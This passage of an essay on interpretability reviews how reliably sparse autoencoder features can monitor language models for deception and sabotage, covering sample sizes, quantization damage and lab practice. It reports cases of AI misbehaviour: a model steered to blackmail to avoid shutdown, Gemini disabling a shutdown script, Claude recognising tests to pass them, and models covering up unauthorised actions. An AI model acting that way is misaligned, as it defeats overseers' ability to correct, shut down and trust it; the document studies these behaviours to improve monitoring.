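Certifying a whole dictionary is not enough to establish that a particular feature is reliable. If a standard required 99 percent of features to pass some test, a dictionary with 16,384 features could meet it with 163 failures, and the deception feature could be one of them. Its chance of failing is probably higher than one in a hundred, because rare features tend to be less reliable and features for misbehaviour are likely to be rare.

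Improving one score can also worsen another. Longer training made more features reappear in a second run but increased absorption in ReLU SAEs. A wider dictionary covers rarer concepts but leaves more gaps in its general features. Setting a demanding threshold for every score could easily rule out every SAE, while setting thresholds for only some would favour the uses that depend on those scores.

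Even for a single feature, the right threshold depends on the claim. A recall of 50 percent can be enough for a useful alarm, but not for showing that deception is absent.

A fixed threshold would also change what developers train for. Nanda and colleagues warn of this risk with any proxy for the real goal. They give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector would score perfectly on a benchmark made of such cases but fail to detect strategic deception.

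Low pass marks could still be useful for rejecting bad dictionaries. If a language model using an SAE's reconstructions predicts text no better than a uniform guess, there is little point in testing the SAE's features one by one. An SAE that passes still needs those tests.

### Requirements for each use

The table lists the requirements for each of the four uses. E marks a requirement that published experiments support, and I marks one inferred from those experiments or from the nature of the use.

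| Test | Exploration | Detection | Assurance of absence | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction across seeds | Optional (I) | Optional, but retest after retraining (E) | Several runs, because each misses features that others find (E) | Only for claims about how the model works (I) |
| L0 check | Optional (I) | Yes, because a low L0 mixes concepts (E) | Yes, and read the scores just below the cutoff (I) | Yes (I) |
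| Frozen or random baselines | Yes, because random networks also give features with good labels (E) | Best feature of an SAE with a frozen encoder (E) | Yes, though it can't reveal missing features (I) | Random directions that damage the output equally (E) |
| Probe or other simple method | Text search and single neurons (E) | Probe trained on the same labelled data (E) | Probe run alongside the feature (I) | Prompting and difference in means (E) |
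| Recall on paraphrases and unfamiliar data | Not needed (I) | Yes, with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold (E) | Yes, with about 300 independent cases of each known kind (I) | Repeat the effect on unfamiliar prompts (I) |
| Causal test | Before calling the feature a cause (E) | Not needed (E) | Ablate the feature in a model known to misbehave (I) | Add and subtract the direction (E) |
| Side effects | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Harmless requests and general ability, at the strength used (E) |

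For detection, the comparison with a probe should come first. It needs only the labelled examples that the other tests use, and if the probe is clearly better, there is no reason to continue with the feature. If the two do equally well, the feature may be preferable, because its description and other examples that activate it can help a reviewer understand an alarm.

Exploration requires a causal test because features with similar descriptions can have different effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner asked a model for the color of grass and found two features that both fired on "green" and promoted words related to green. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what later layers compute. Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The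 second feature was related to numerical codes for colors. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this feature, the answer changed from green's code to blue's.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from their descriptions. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that most activate each feature, and 0.446 when it also saw the words each feature promotes. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also shown which later features each candidate connects to. An auditor who picks a cause from the usual descriptions is therefore doing little better than guessing, at least among features this similar.

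The same problem arose with blackmail, a more serious behaviour. Several features appeared to represent desperation, so the researchers added each one's direction to Claude Haiku 4.5's activations in a scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature made it do so. The other features' connections suggested that they were involved in describing desperation rather than acting on it. A report that "the desperation feature" was active would therefore mean little without a test to show which of these features it was.

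Ablation can only partly test whether an inactive deception feature means that a model isn't deceiving. If a model known to deceive keeps deceiving after the developer removes the feature, it must have another way to produce the behaviour, so it could deceive while the feature is inactive. If the deception stops, the model needs the feature for the kinds of deception tested, but may not need it for others.

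### How many positive cases a low miss rate needs

Suppose a feature misses a share m of the cases it should catch. The chance that a test with n independent cases shows no miss is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A developer who tests 299 cases and finds no miss can say, at 95 percent confidence, that the feature's miss rate is below 1 percent, because a feature that missed 1 percent of cases would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing that result. The same claim requires 473 cases if there is one miss and 628 if there are two. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 cases without a miss. The developer has to fix the number of cases beforehand and must not use the same cases to set the threshold.

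Published tests of individual features are far smaller than this, since researchers designed them to compare many features at once. Tian and colleagues generated ten new texts for each feature. A feature that fires on all ten could still miss up to 26 percent of such texts. Bal used eight positive prompts per concept on GPT-2, which raises the limit to 31 percent.

The cases also have to be independent, which is harder than it sounds. Say a developer writes ten scenarios and has a language model produce 30 versions of each. If a feature that catches one version always catches the other 29, the 300 cases carry no more information than ten. If the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is

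300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19

and the miss rate could still be about 14 percent.

A larger sample can't show whether a feature detects kinds of misbehaviour that the test leaves out. If a fifth of real deception consists of phishing emails and the feature never fires on them, a random sample of 300 real cases would almost certainly reveal the failure, but 300 cases of lying about code would not. Testing each kind separately takes about 300 cases per kind, or 3,000 for ten kinds, and still leaves out any kind that nobody thought to test.

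Developers mostly can't draw a random sample of real cases. If sabotage occurs in one conversation in 100,000, finding 300 cases would mean reading about 30 million conversations, which would take people 500,000 hours at a minute each. An AI reviewer could do it faster, but the sample would contain only the sabotage that the reviewer recognises, which is probably also the easiest for a feature to catch. Using the feature itself to find the cases would be worse, because its measured recall would be 100 percent however many cases it missed.

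Developers stage misbehaviour by telling a model to lie, fine-tuning it to misbehave, or putting it in a situation that tempts it. Each method may produce internal states that differ from those of a model that misbehaves spontaneously. In experiments by Moustafa and colleagues, probes trained on one kind of lie did worse than chance on another. Models also recognise staged situations. Nanda and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them. If a model misbehaves in a situation it takes for a test, a feature may be responding partly to the pretence.

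A developer can reduce this problem by staging the same behaviour in several ways and holding one out while choosing the feature and its threshold. If recall drops sharply on the held-out version, it would probably drop on real cases too. If recall stays about the same, that is modest evidence that the feature doesn't depend on how the behaviour was staged.

### When a result expires

A test result applies to the model the developer tested, but companies often change a model between testing and release. One common change is quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Companies usually check that the quantized model predicts text about as well as the original. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether the model's features also stay the same.

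Duan kept the SAE fixed, ran the same text through the original and the quantized model, and computed the correlation between each feature's values in the two. A feature survived if the correlation was above 0.9 and counted as damaged if it was below 0.5. These are the results for a Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Features damaged |
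|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of the features had changed noticeably. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have made the model better, and the improvement may reflect how Duan measured perplexity, in separate blocks of 256 tokens. However, the 6-bit model also had a lower perplexity than the original when tested with longer contexts, and only half of its features survived. Either way, someone who checked only perplexity would have missed the changes to the features. Pythia-70M showed the same gradual loss of features, but its perplexity rose at every step.

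The damage may be smaller in practice. Duan used the simplest method, which rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. Common alternatives such as GPTQ and AWQ are designed to limit the resulting error. At 8 bits, even simple rounding left almost every feature intact.

The figures may also be too optimistic for safety work. Duan excluded rare features, those that fired on at most one token in 1,000, which left 7,144 of the 16,384. Correlation is also unaffected by changes in scale. If quantization shrinks all of a feature's values by a fifth, the correlation is still 1, but a monitor with its threshold at 5 will miss a case that used to score 6 and now scores 4.8.

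Developers can use a feature's peak activation to partly predict whether it will survive compression. In the quarter of Gemma features with the lowest peaks, only 5 percent survived quantization to 6 bits, compared with 92 percent in the highest quarter. Pruning, which deletes small weights, changed largely the same features when Duan matched its effect on perplexity to that of quantization. A feature that never fires strongly is therefore a poor choice for monitoring a compressed model.

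Fine-tuning may be a more serious problem because it changes the model's behaviour on purpose. This is an inference, since the quantization experiment didn't cover fine-tuning. Some features remain useful, as the toxic persona feature helped to identify misaligned models after fine-tuning. But a model can also learn something in fine-tuning for which an older SAE has no feature, as in the audit where the SAE's training data lacked the synthetic documents. A developer should therefore repeat the recall test after each round of fine-tuning, and until then should not rely on any earlier assurance that something is absent from the model.

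Old test cases may not be enough to check the feature in a new version of the model, because the transcripts came from the earlier version. When the new version reads a lie that another model wrote, its activations may differ from those it has when it lies itself. For behaviours of this kind, the developer has to produce new cases with the new model, so the sample-size problem returns with each release.

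Software can matter too, though much less. When Bal ran the same code with the same PyTorch version on Linux and Windows, the degraded SAE had three matched features that never fired on one system and four on the other. The extra feature was so close to the TopK cutoff that rounding differences determined whether it was active. A claim about a feature should therefore specify the model version, its quantization, the SAE and the threshold, as well as the software if the feature is often close to the cutoff.

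### How laboratories use SAEs now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then gave them a lower priority because the results did not justify the effort. Nanda and colleagues think they made significant tactical errors, mainly by measuring progress through reconstruction and sparsity instead of testing SAEs on practical tasks. They learned far more from such tasks, including the one on which SAE probes did badly with unfamiliar prompts. They still consider SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal or a model's representation of whether it knows about a person or place. For studying something already identified, they recommend building a dataset instead.

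More broadly, they advise trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't look inside the model. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. An SAE might have found a feature that would be labeled "self-preservation" here, and that label could have been quite misleading.

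A weakness of this approach is that models may stop writing down the reasoning that matters. This concern helped change the priorities of Anthropic's team over the year to December 2026, and Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of real incidents, such as attempts by models to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and one feature's label alone would be weak evidence of that.

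During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to form hypotheses, then tested them with other interpretability techniques and varied prompts. The varied prompts are probably the better check, because two tools that read the same activations can be wrong in the same way. The same approach would suit SAE features. It doesn't require the dictionary to meet a quality threshold, since the feature only has to suggest something that other evidence can confirm or refute. But it doesn't help with behaviours for which the SAE has no feature.

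### Better SAEs or other tools

Supporters of further work on SAEs can point out that many of the failures came from poor training. Centering the activations greatly increased the number of biological concepts that a protein SAE covered, Matryoshka training removed most of the absorption on first letters, and in two days an AI model raised the scores on synthetic data to the level of linear probes. Unlike natural language autoencoders, SAEs also use little enough compute to run on every token. They also give a number that a developer can test. Anthropic is still working on them, and a group in its fellows program described turn-averaged SAEs in the June edition of *Circuits Updates* (2026). Nanda and colleagues concede that open-ended research may produce the most important insights, and say that their team disagrees about how much of it to do.

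However, better training may not fix everything. Part of the reconstruction error barely shrinks as dictionaries grow, and rare concepts seem to need impractically wide dictionaries. Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, avoid some of these limits. It uses a single matrix per layer, rather than a dictionary, to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The October edition of *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents an improved version, the J++ lens, which more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

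A more radical objection is that SAEs solve a problem that modern models hardly have. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The last layer of the image model Inception v1 had almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata trained a version with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neurons had one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately), and another 7 percent had two related jobs.

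If that is right, a developer may not need an SAE. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These weak responses may be a harmless extension of the same idea when the goal is to explain what the neuron does, but they would cause many of the false alarms in a monitor. A neuron used for monitoring would therefore have to pass the same detection tests as an SAE feature.

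The dispute is about how well each tool finds problems that nobody has described in advance, and labelled benchmarks provide little evidence about that. A fairer comparison would be to plant various hidden behaviours in several models and give auditors equal time and computing power to find them with SAEs, neurons, natural language autoencoders or plain text search. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, which was similar, the SAE did not reliably help, but the experiment covered only one planted motive in one model.
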